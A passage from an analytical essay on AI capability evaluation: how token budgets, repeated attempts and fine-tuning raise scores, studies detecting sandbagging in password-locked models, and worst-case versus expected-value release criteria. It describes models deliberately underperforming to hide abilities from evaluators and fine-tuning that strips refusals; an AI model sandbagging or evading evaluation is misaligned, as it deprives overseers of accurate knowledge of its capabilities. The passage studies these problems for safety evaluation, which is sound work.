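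There is wide variation around the two large averages, at plus or minus 10 or 11 points, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI reported that performance on these two benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. A benchmark can therefore have a large elicitation gap or almost none, depending on the evaluator's starting budget. On HealthBench, however, a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference.

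The rules for using the tokens also affected the scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit further answers added about 9 points when it received no feedback, and about 25 when it learned whether each answer was right. Which figure is relevant depends on how soon an attacker can tell whether an attempt worked. Someone trying to break into a computer can usually tell at once, but someone following advice about a laboratory procedure may not find out for days.

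McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt at a task as successful if any of the submitted answers was correct, even if the model couldn't tell which one. This scores the model by its best answer, which suits an attacker who can check them all. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

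Splitting a fixed number of tokens among ten separate attempts, instead of using them all on one long attempt, raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it added only 3 points, and it lowered the scores of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because each attempt ended too soon. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from separate attempts than older ones. An evaluator who chose ten short attempts because they worked well for last year's models could therefore underestimate this year's models.

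Even the raised budgets were sometimes too small to show a model's limit. All six models on TerminalBench were still improving when they ran out of tokens, as were all ten models that AISI had tested on capture-the-flag tasks. McFadyen and colleagues describe the gains they measured as a conservative lower bound because they used no specialised scaffolds or elaborate search methods.

### Fine-tuning an open-weight model

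Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker with machine learning expertise, relevant training data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. The researchers trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained one version to do better at biology, with access to a web browser, and another to do better at hacking exercises.

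The effect varied greatly between biology tests. On one that required long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to respond, while the fine-tuned model scored above human experts. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned model still scored below the experts, even though the researchers had trained it specifically on that skill. They attributed the overall improvement partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability.

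Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged below "High", the level beneath "Critical" in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach "High" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

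Including the zero from the written test in an average would be misleading, because anyone with the weights and modest skill can remove the refusals. However, the stronger method did not change the decision, because the model stayed below the threshold even after training with OpenAI's best techniques. The model had already had extensive training of the same kind before the experiment, so the researchers expected specific improvements rather than a dramatic change. This agrees with METR's 2024 conclusion about models that have already had competent fine-tuning.

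Wallace and colleagues also had several copies of the model answer each question independently and took the most popular answer. This did not raise scores on two biology tests. Voting is a weaker use of repeated attempts than counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeds, because it discards a correct answer that only a few copies find.

The experiment measures what OpenAI could do in August 2025, not what someone with later techniques might achieve.

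### What academic papers disclose

These experiments state their methods in detail, but most academic evaluations do not. *Frontier Lag* examined 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4% of those with full text available gave the evaluation date. Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often turn this on or off. Among papers that tested such models, 21.2% of the full texts and 2.2% of the abstracts disclosed the setting. A certifier who wanted to add a published score to a method set therefore usually could not tell which method had produced it.

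The audit's main measurement is of which model researchers chose, not how well they elicited it. It compares the tested model with the best one publicly available at the time, using an index from the research organisation Epoch AI on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the lag was growing by about 4 points a year. However, the auditors had to estimate most of the evaluation dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the median lag was only 3.5 points, although researchers who report dates may also choose models more carefully.

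Researchers may elicit a model well without describing how, so disclosure is an imperfect guide to the quality of elicitation. The auditors showed that readers usually can't judge the elicitation, but they did not repeat any of the evaluations, so they can't say how many of the papers' conclusions better elicitation would overturn.

### Sandbagging as a common cause

Trying several methods protects an evaluator against the failure of any one of them, provided that they fail for different reasons. If three methods would each miss an ability 30% of the time, independently of one another, all three would miss it only about 3% of the time. Now add a 10% chance that the model hides the ability from all of them. The chance that every method misses it rises to about 12%, and adding more methods with the same weakness cannot bring it below 10%. Taking the highest score does not help when the model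 hides the ability, because every score is then too low.

Researchers find out which elicitation methods can overcome sandbagging by testing them on positive controls, models known to have the ability in question. They usually train a model to do badly on a test unless the prompt contains a password. They can then measure its full ability with the password and check how much of it an elicitation method recovers without the password.

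*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) tested whether a blue team of investigators could identify sandbagging models. A red team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and gave some of the five odd habits to confuse the investigators. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly identifying all three harmless models as sandbaggers.

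In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in every sandbagging model. This exposed the sandbagging model that the team had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because the same training sometimes raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging.

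An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do can count that last effect as a real result. The model can reach the higher score with a little training, so that score belongs in the method set whatever the reason for the lower one. The error is to treat the increase as proof that the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing possible sandbagging, but consider it less reliable for detecting sandbagging.

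The training examples had to come from the test in question. Training on correct answers to other tests did not reliably restore performance, and neither did training the models not to refuse. The blue team took its examples from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, but evaluators of the most advanced models may have no stronger model to use. The contest also involved only one blue team and tests with clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with passwords may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag to pursue their own goals.

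Two later studies recovered hidden performance by intervening in a model's internal activity. One of them, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, August 2026), tested eleven password-trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. As a model answered, the method shifted part of its internal activity to the value it takes when the model performs honestly. This recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance on multiple-choice questions, as much as fine-tuning did. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the right adjustment. On three models from another group's benchmark, the method recovered 99%, 94% and 44%.

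Each pair contained one example of the model performing honestly and one of it sandbagging. Le and colleagues could obtain both because they knew how to switch the behaviour on and off. An evaluator who only suspects sandbagging may have no honest example to pair with the sandbagging one. An adjustment that worked for one origin of sandbagging did not work for another, and the method recovered nothing from "circuit-broken" models, which had received further training that changes their internal activity.

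In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (November 2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues used prompts to make four open models answer general-knowledge questions wrongly. They then switched off a small share of each model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, choosing those whose connections had weakened most during sandbagging. This recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off random heads did, though the amount varied by model, and it reduced accuracy under honest instructions by at most 1.25 points. They needed an honest version of each model for comparison. A model that fails because it was prompted to may also be easier to restore than one that sandbags without being prompted.

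These cases are all artificial, and there is less evidence about sandbagging in released models. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. The auditing game gives some reason for caution about such reports, because a team that had 160 hours to look for sandbagging in five models still missed a case.

### How predictable the gaps have become

Evaluators can now partly predict how the token budget affects scores. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time the task takes a skilled human, using 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. An evaluator can therefore tell in advance that a cap of 2.5 million tokens will cut off the longest tasks, and that failures on them are weak evidence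 about the model's ability. For example, no model completed AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones", which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Results vary widely around this trend, and AISI has tested it only on cyber and software tasks. It is still unclear in that work whether low-budget runs can predict the results of high-budget ones. Newer models generally gain more from large budgets, but they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

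Other elicitation methods have no comparable rule. AISI has said that elicitation techniques often transfer poorly between models and tasks, as happened with Starace's failed prediction. A model's earlier post-training gives some indication of how much elicitation will raise its scores, since METR found limited gains with GPT-4 and OpenAI found limited gains with gpt-oss, both of which their developer had already trained well. However, the cyber time horizon of the leading models of 2026 still grew sevenfold when only the budget was increased, despite their post-training.

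## The case for the worst-case criterion and its limits

A certifier who goes by the highest score is planning for the most dangerous method in the set. People make such worst-case assumptions for several reasons, which Buck Shlegeris argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* they often confuse. The reason matters because it determines what would count as evidence that the assumption is too pessimistic.

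Sometimes an opponent is looking for the worst case. Suppose ten clever people check every action that a misaligned AI proposes. Very few of its possible actions may be disastrous and subtle enough to get past them, but the AI is searching for exactly those actions, so their rarity offers little protection. Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, describes this as being "optimized against". Someone who doubts this danger would have to show that nothing is searching for such actions, or that they don't exist or are too hard to find.

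In other situations nobody is searching for a bad outcome, but a large share of the possible outcomes is bad. Training, for example, isn't aimed at producing a dangerous model. If half of the models it might produce were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about even. How common dangerous models are matters more here than whether one is possible, so people who disagree should argue about the proportions.

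People sometimes assume the worst case without expecting it to happen. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a cipher that is secure under that assumption is also secure when nobody is listening. A researcher may also work on unlikely disasters because effort makes the most difference there, or because there are so many that at least one is likely to happen. If each of 100 independent failures has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

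Outside attackers are the clearest example of opponents who search for weaknesses. Sandbagging calls for two judgements. A model that is hiding an ability may search for weaknesses in the tests, and the evaluator should assume that it will find them. But the training process is not an opponent, so the evaluator should judge whether it produced such a model by how often training does so. Shlegeris admits to having confused questions of this sort shortly before writing the post.

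No opponent is involved when an evaluator simply doesn't know about better elicitation methods. Evidence such as AISI's data on token budgets helps to estimate how much those methods would add. An opponent can become involved once other people can experiment with the model. Anyone who has the weights can try each new technique as researchers publish it, so an attacker may later choose a method that the evaluator missed.

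### Attackers who choose the method that works

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss before its release because they thought that testing only the released version had a key flaw, since determined attackers could modify the model. The general argument assumes that an attacker has several methods available, wants the attack to succeed, can find out which method works best, and has the resources to use it. If so, the attacker will use the best method, and the low scores from the other methods are irrelevant.

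A certifier can accept this argument and still use probabilities. In the running example, the attacker has only a 10% chance of using method D, the one method that reaches the threshold, which implies that the attacker is bad at choosing methods. A certifier who accepted the three premises would raise that probability to nearly 100%, and the expected-value criterion would then give almost the same answer as the worst-case criterion.

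The premise that attackers can find the best method is the most doubtful. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use leading models of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Novices with the models were about four times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

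However, the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with the models' help. On the question-and-answer tests, the researchers gave the models only the questions, without examples or elaborate elicitation. Many of the novices would therefore have scored higher by copying the model's answers. A certifier who used the models' own scores would have overestimated what the novices could achieve on these tests.

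Laboratory work may widen the gap between benchmark results and the help that models give in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which novices carried out experiments with or without access to language models. The trial found no improvement in the main outcome, completing a sequence of tasks modelled on reverse genetics, a technique scientists use to build modified viruses. So few people in either group completed the sequence that this result is not very informative. Access to the models did reduce the time and number of attempts needed for one of the tasks, growing cells. The paper suggests that benchmarks may overstate what models offer to untrained novices, but also that the trial may understate what more proficient users could do.

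These studies weaken the attacker-selection argument for novices in biology, though less than they seem to. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were staff paid hourly with no bonus for right answers, so they had less reason than an attacker to look for a better method. The better method was also very easy to adopt, and a user could close much of the gap at once by learning to trust the model more. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old. The argument is stronger in cybersecurity, because quick feedback lets an attacker try one method after another.

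Skilled attackers may find a good elicitation method but decide it isn't worth the effort. Barnett and Thiergart note that a sophisticated group might find it easier to pursue its goal directly than to spend heavily on eliciting a model no better than its own experts. They expect this protection to disappear if models exceed human ability or enable attacks on a scale that people could not manage.

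### The evaluator as a stand-in for the attacker

An attacker who chooses perfectly among elicitation methods can still do no better than the best method available to them. The evaluator's highest score bounds what the attacker can achieve only if the evaluator elicits the model at least as well. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* bases its account of capability testing on this condition. The developer replaces each untrusted person or model with a "bounding adversary", a stand-in that is at least as dangerous, and measures what the stand-in can do.

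The account begins with a measure of risk in a particular deployment, such as the number of hidden weaknesses that a model inserts into a company's code each month. The developer then constructs a proxy task, elicits the model's best performance on it, and uses the result to estimate an upper limit on the original measure. Put mathematically, the substitution holds if, for every method a that an attacker could use, the evaluator has tried some method e with

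s(e) ≥ s(a).

The evaluator's highest score is then at least as high as any score the attacker could get, apart from measurement error. The evaluator doesn't have to know or use the attacker's method. But this bound applies only to the proxy task, so a separate argument has to connect the proxy to the real attack.

Redwood Research thinks that the comparison between testers and human attackers depends mostly on labour and skill. In its example, a testing team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try to misuse a model, and would probably be more skilled. The team wouldn't be more capable than the whole open-source AI community, but it could use any better scaffold that community published as easily as a terrorist could.

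The last point holds only if the team keeps testing. A result from March doesn't cover a scaffold published in June, and no testing team can find everything that machine learning researchers will later discover. Redwood Research therefore applies the substitution to a fixed deployment, where the model and its surroundings don't change. The developer can treat a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and repeat the tests as techniques improve. If the model stays secure on the developer's servers, the developer can also respond when a retest gives a worse result. After releasing the weights, the developer can still retest the model but can no longer withdraw it.

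Evaluators may also need advantages over the people who will use the model later, because evaluators typically have weeks to test it, while users have years and are far more numerous. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) suggest giving evaluators the ability to fine-tune the model and a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access through an interface. An evaluator who can train the model and doesn't have to overcome refusals may outperform a much larger number of people who have neither advantage. If attackers steal the weights, they gain the same access as the evaluators, and the earlier test result no longer bounds what they can do.

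OpenAI knew that everyone would have the gpt-oss weights, so it relied on its advantage in skill and resources. For example, Wallace and colleagues assembled some training data that they thought a novice would lack the expertise to collect. Their result was therefore a generous estimate of what a novice could have achieved alone at the time, but a much less reliable upper bound on what a state could achieve.

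The substitution is harder when the model itself is the adversary. The evaluator then needs a version of the model that performs at least as well in the test as the original would in use. Redwood Research distinguishes several reasons a model might underperform in a test. It may be sandbagging, it may still tend to avoid harmful tasks after training, or it may be imitating how a human would do the task even though it could use a better method.

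Fine-tuning can remove these behaviours if the model also shows them on the training tasks and the training penalises them. Either condition can fail. Suppose a developer trains a model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. If the model sandbags on only one of the test tasks, such as secretly cooperating with another AI, it can perform honestly throughout training and still hide that ability in the test. Training on human demonstrations also fails to draw out strategies that no human would use. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts, so training them to copy the experts might have made them worse.

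Selective sandbagging is risky for a model, according to Redwood Research. Unexpected weakness in a few important tasks may look suspicious, and weakness across many tasks gives ordinary training more opportunities to remove it. The developer can also test its elicitation method on positive controls, but this shows only whether the method recovers abilities that the developer already knows how to observe, and a sufficiently capable model might sandbag on that test too. The worst-case criterion is easy to justify when a model is hiding something, but the evaluator may be unable to find the worst case.

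### Costly and irreversible mistakes

Another argument for the worst-case criterion is that missing a danger can be more harmful and harder to reverse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm leads to unnecessary safeguards or a delayed release, whereas a missed danger could lead to an epidemic or the failure of critical infrastructure. The developer can drop an unnecessary safeguard, but it can't recall published weights or undo an attack. On this view, the certifier should act as though the most dangerous possibility were true.

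The premises are reasonable for severe risks, but they justify a weaker conclusion. The expected-value criterion already accounts for the difference between the harm from a missed danger and the burden of safeguards. If the harm is 1,000 times as great as the burden of the safeguards that would prevent it, safeguards are justified under that criterion once the probability of the danger exceeds 0.1%. A larger ratio lowers this threshold, but the probability still matters. Barnett and Thiergart themselves apply a probability standard when they recommend that development of high-risk systems stop unless the assumptions behind the safety tests hold "with very high probability".

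When a release is irreversible, the certifier has reason to consider a longer period. For a hosted model, the method set has to cover what attackers might do before the next retest. For published weights, it has to cover every technique that will appear while people still use the model. OpenAI still did not adopt a pure worst-case criterion for gpt-oss. Because it could do little after the release, Wallace and colleagues gave more weight than in earlier releases to the harm the model would add to what existing models already made possible.

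The best-known criticism of the worst-case criterion is that it ignores how unlikely the worst case may be. Harsanyi (1975) made this criticism in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, in response to the philosopher John Rawls, who had used a form of the criterion called maximin to derive principles of justice. In Harsanyi's example, someone in New York must choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires an immediate flight. Dying in a plane crash is worse than having a bad job, so maximin rules out the move, however small the chance of a crash and however much better the Chicago job. The same reasoning would stop people from crossing a street or driving over a bridge.

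Harsanyi thought maximin's underlying fault was a lack of continuity. Suppose someone values staying alive 100,000 times as much as the difference between the jobs. An expected-value reasoner would fly if the chance of a crash were below about one in 100,000. Maximin rules out flying whether the chance is one in ten or one in a trillion, and allows it only when the chance is exactly zero. Likewise, in the running example, cutting the probability of method D from 10% to one in a million would not change the worst case.

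Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when the expected utility of its choice is as high, or almost as high, as that of the best alternative. He held that when maximin and expected-utility maximization recommend very different policies, expected-utility maximization always gives the reasonable one. Severe and fairly likely dangers are therefore no problem for his view, since both criteria call for safeguards.

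A defender of the worst-case criterion can reply that plane crashes stay rare because, in Shlegeris's terms, nothing is optimising against the traveller. An attacker who can search for a method that works may make a rare success common. This reply holds when the danger comes from a capable attacker, but Harsanyi's objection still applies to dangers that no one is searching for, such as the chance that ordinary training has produced a model that sandbags.

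Harsanyi's traveller could also look up how often planes crash, but a certifier has no comparable record for attacks that nobody has yet made. The probability is therefore harder to estimate, but it is still relevant. Even a rough argument that it is below one in a million could change a reasonable decision. Under the worst-case criterion, such an argument can only be a reason to leave the possibility out of the set.

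As Harsanyi acknowledged, his example also makes the simplifying assumption that someone who stayed in New York had no chance of dying soon from any other cause. Without that assumption, death would be the worst outcome of both jobs and maximin could not choose between them. A release decision can have the same problem. If criminals can already carry out an equally destructive attack with another public model, the worst outcome is the same whether or not the developer releases its own. The certifier then has to estimate how much the release raises the probability of the attack.

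### Whether a maximum is harder to manipulate

Under the expected-value criterion, a developer that wants its model to pass can argue to the certifier that attackers will rarely use the most dangerous method. Outsiders would find this hard to disprove, and giving that method a slightly lower probability can be enough to avoid the safeguards. The worst-case criterion takes the maximum score, so the developer has no weights to argue about and cannot lower the result by adding weak methods to the set.

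The argument is sound if someone other than the developer has fixed the set of elicitation methods. A developer that chooses its own can keep the maximum down by trying few methods or weak ones. If its best score is 35% and the threshold is 40%, it has a good reason to stop testing, because another method can raise the maximum but can't lower it. Rerunning a task until the model succeeds can instead inflate the maximum, which was one of METR's reasons for averaging.

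A dishonest developer could also train a model to hide its abilities from a regulator. The red team in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game trained some models to hide their abilities, and these were harder to detect when trained to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model than when trained to behave as though instructed to underperform. An honest developer might do something similar by accident. Taylor and colleagues warn that trying to remove dangerous knowledge with a shallow technique may only teach the model to conceal it.

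If such a model underperforms under every method in the set, even the maximum score will be too low. The certifier would need to include training on correct answers to the test, which restored full performance in the game, and to let someone other than the developer do the training. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and justify their assumption that the elicitation was adequate, and that outside experts review the justification. A certifier who combined results by expected value could require the same review and have the experts set the probabilities too.

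### The highest of several lower bounds

Barnett and Thiergart's view that tests establish only lower bounds supports using the maximum score. Let C be the score that the best feasible method would reach. No tested method has a true score above C, so the highest true score is closer to C than any average of the true scores, unless they are all equal. If C were 60% in the running example, the highest score of 50% would be 10 points too low and the weighted mean of 21% would be 39 points too low.

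This holds for true scores, but lucky runs and cheating can push a measured score above the true one, and taking the maximum favors such errors. The worst-case criterion also assumes that the certifier wants to know C. If the only realistic attackers are novices who use the model badly, the best feasible score may exaggerate the danger from them.

The highest score is the closest available lower bound on a model's capability, but it can still be far too low. Barnett and Thiergart's main example is a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, on which GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 5% of the time. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model succeeded 71% of the time on a single attempt and 100% with several. A certifier who had treated the highest score before Naptime as the model's capability would have underestimated it by more than 60 percentage points. Barnett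 and Thiergart add that a model might learn a missing skill from material it sees during a task. Fine-tuning also can't reliably draw out an ability to find new types of flaw, because nobody has examples of them to train on.

Barnett and Thiergart consider the problem much less serious for misuse than for a model that acts on its own. For misuse, the evaluator needs to match only what human attackers can elicit, which is the condition in Redwood Research's substitution. For an autonomous model there is no human standard, so the evaluator would have to elicit performance close to the true limit of the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to justify assuming that an evaluator has done so.

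Later work has both strengthened and qualified their position. Mahran strengthens it by proving that no amount of elicitation can expose a model that imitates a weaker one exactly. If the imitation is inexact, Mahran suggests combining evaluators who notice different things. The group can tell two inputs apart if any member can, so it may draw more distinctions than any single member. Combining evaluators would sometimes be a better use of effort than adding another elicitation method.

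*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes, among other weaknesses, that the safety case's tests of stealth were less independent of one another than a reader might assume from their number. The highest score from ten similar tests may be little more informative than the score from one.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, disputes the stronger claim that negative results are worthless. Suppose a method produces a harmful result with probability q₁ if the model is dangerous and q₀ if its risk is acceptable. After n independent failures, the odds that the model is dangerous change by a factor of

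((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ.

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, a single failure cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of their previous value. If q₀ is 0.85, it cuts them only to two thirds. If both are 0.9, a failure provides no evidence, because the method is equally likely to succeed on dangerous and acceptable models. A high success rate alone is therefore a poor guide to which elicitation methods to include in the set. Evaluators also need to know how often each method "succeeds" on models without the capability.

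Kaur's figures are illustrations, and few evaluators have measured such rates for their own methods. Kaur also agrees with Barnett and Thiergart that failures provide almost no evidence about whether any elicitation method at all could make the model produce the harmful result, however many times the evaluator repeats the test.

### Where the method set ends

If the highest tested score is too low, a developer can consider more methods, but there is no natural place to stop. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers who plan to publish a model's weights to consider everything later users could do to its built-in safeguards. Its list includes fine-tuning, editing or removing parts of the network, merging the model with others, and distillation, in which a second model learns from the first one's outputs. It adds that existing safeguards typically fail against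 at least one of these methods. A developer who required safeguards to survive all of them probably could not publish the weights of any model with a dangerous capability.

The usual reply is to limit the set to a specified kind of attacker. Wallace and colleagues did this by assuming a budget of several million dollars, and their worst case was mild enough for OpenAI to release gpt-oss. But any such limit depends on a judgement about which attackers are likely. A certifier who leaves out an attacker with a billion dollars presumably thinks that attacker is improbable or has better options. The certifier is therefore still using probabilities to choose the set, even though the worst-case criterion doesn't use them within it.

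Barnett and Thiergart would accept the stricter result. In *Declare and Justify* they propose that regulation halt development if the developer can't justify its assumptions, and they think developers can't currently justify many of them. They would still run the tests for information, but wouldn't accept the results as proof of safety. This position is consistent, but under it the decision no longer depends on how far below the threshold the model scored. People who reject it need to argue that the drawbacks of halting are too great or that the assumptions are easier to justify than Barnett and Thiergart believe.

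Wald's worst-case criterion compares the worst outcome of releasing a model with the worst outcome of withholding it, so it doesn't automatically favour withholding. If defenders would have used the model to find flaws in hospital software, the worst outcome of withholding it might be that criminals find those flaws first. A certifier who considers every possible misuse of a released model but only the ordinary consequences of withholding it has applied the criterion only to releasing it.

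### Skills that fine-tuning teaches

Fine-tuning also makes it hard to decide what belongs in the set, because it may bring out an ability the model already has or teach it a new one. With enough data and computing power, an evaluator could train a harmless model to do dangerous things, and the highest score would then reflect the training more than the original model.

The type of training does not show whether a capability was elicited or created. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that training on good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviours it would never have produced on its own. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, may only make existing behaviours more frequent.

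Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model absorbs. The researcher trains the model on a series of examples and records its error on each one just before training on it. The excess description length is

Σ (error on example i before training on it − error on new examples after all the training).

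In an invented case with 1,000 training examples, a model's error starts at 2 bits per example and ends at 0.5. If the model already had the ability, its error might stay at 2 bits for the first 10 examples and then drop at once to 0.5, for a total of 10 × 1.5 = 15 bits above the final level. If it had to learn the skill gradually, the error might fall steadily over all 1,000 examples, for a total of about 750 bits. The scores before and after training would be the same in both cases, but an attacker would need far more data in the second.

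Quick improvement is not conclusive, because a model that is only learning the expected answer format also improves quickly at first. The measure also depends on the training algorithm. Donoway and colleagues support it with proofs and simplified models, so it is not yet a practical test for certifiers.

The distinction between revealing a skill and teaching one matters for safety mainly because it affects the resources an attacker needs. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to bring out an ability that is already present, while teaching a new one presents a higher and more predictable barrier. An attacker with enough resources for the training gets a dangerous model either way. The evaluator should therefore include fine-tuning in the method set, whether it reveals a skill or teaches one, if the relevant attacker could obtain the data, computing power and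 expertise.

The cost can fall suddenly after a release, because only one person has to do the work. Wallace and colleagues observe that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. If someone with the necessary expertise published a version trained for biology or hacking, a novice could download it without collecting data or paying for training.

Fine-tuning also complicates comparisons between models. If the same training would make an older public model just as dangerous, a high score after fine-tuning doesn't show that the new release adds much risk. A fair comparison would give both models the same training. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open models, and they acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the rivals' worst-case capabilities. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which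 is the safer error when deciding whether to release a model.

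## The case for expected value and its limits

Overestimating a model's danger may be the safer error, but it still does harm. Restricting a harmless model delays useful work, and in cybersecurity it also denies access to defenders. A certifier that could err in either direction needs to consider how likely each error is as well as how bad it would be.

Suppose a certifier makes 100 decisions like the one in the running example, where the attacker has a 10% chance of using method D and safeguards cost 15 units. Adding safeguards every time costs 1,500 units. Never adding them leads to about ten successful attacks, which do 1,000 units of harm. The worst-case criterion still favors adding safeguards every time, although this costs more in total and the safeguards prevent nothing in about 90 of the releases. This long-run argument is weaker for a catastrophe so large that it would leave no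 later decisions to average over.

The worst-case criterion can also lead a certifier to refuse useful information. Suppose a perfect test, costing 1 unit, reveals which method the attacker will use. The certifier could then add safeguards only if that method is D. The largest possible loss would be 16, from the test and safeguards together, compared with 15 from adding safeguards without testing. A certifier following Wald's rule would therefore reject the test. But the expected loss with the test is 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.5, compared with 10 for the best choice without it, so a certifier minimizing expected loss would use it.

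### Risks and safeguards on one scale

Probabilities also make it possible to compare things that capability thresholds keep apart. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, translate both into expected harm per year. For each type of attack, this is

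number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success.

The calculation adds up the increase that AI causes across all types of attack, then multiplies the total by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 if the general public can use the model through the developer's servers and lower if access is restricted. It can be above 1 if the developer publishes the weights, because users can then remove the safeguards.

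A certifier can use this scale to judge whether a safeguard reduces harm enough to justify its cost, or whether restricting access would reduce harm more than retraining the model. A maximum score isn't enough to answer either question. The comparison is only as accurate as the numbers behind it, and it should include the benefits of release. Anterola and colleagues leave out how AI helps defenders, a gap they think should be filled.

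### What a risk tolerance presupposes

Many people who distrust probabilities still say that some level of risk is acceptable, but they can't apply a rule that forbids more than a 1% chance of catastrophe unless they estimate that chance. Other industries have much stricter limits. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that US aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours.

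Nuclear regulators began using probabilities after a worst-case argument failed. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post by the same research team, the early case for reactor safety was that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach the barriers. Regulators then had to argue that severe accidents were possible but sufficiently improbable. The US regulator's benchmark for core damage is now less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per reactor per year.

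This argument shows that applying a risk tolerance requires probabilities, but not that it requires the expected-value criterion. A 1% limit forbids a release with a 1.1% risk however great its benefits, and permits one with a 0.9% risk even if it has no benefits. Someone maximizing expected value would weigh the benefits in both cases.

### The argument from consistency

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. The person can rank any two gambles (completeness), and the rankings contain no cycles (transitivity). If one gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is equally good (continuity). Someone who prefers gamble A to gamble B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is (independence). Leonard Savage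 later extended the result to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities, by showing that preferences that meet similar conditions imply a set of probabilities.

The worst-case criterion violates independence, because an unrelated risk can change how it ranks two options. In the running example, it ranks safeguards, with a loss of 15, above a release that might lead to a loss of 100. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether an unrelated disaster causes a loss of 100 in place of these outcomes, whatever the certifier does. The worst outcome is then 100 with or without safeguards, so the criterion no longer gives a reason to add them.

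A defender of the worst-case criterion can reject one of the conditions. Completeness is the most doubtful here, because it requires a certifier to rank two releases even with no idea which is more likely to lead to an attack. Some criteria drop completeness and use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The theorems also put few constraints on the probabilities. Two certifiers can both be consistent even if one thinks the attacker has a 90% chance of using method D and the other thinks the chance is 0.1%.

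An expected-utility calculation can use losses that aren't proportional to deaths or dollars. A certifier who regards one disaster with a million victims as worse than a thousand disasters with a thousand victims each can assign the single disaster a larger loss than the thousand combined. Someone who favours the worst-case criterion only because they think very large catastrophes deserve extra weight can therefore express that view within the expected-value criterion.

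### How much evidence a release requires

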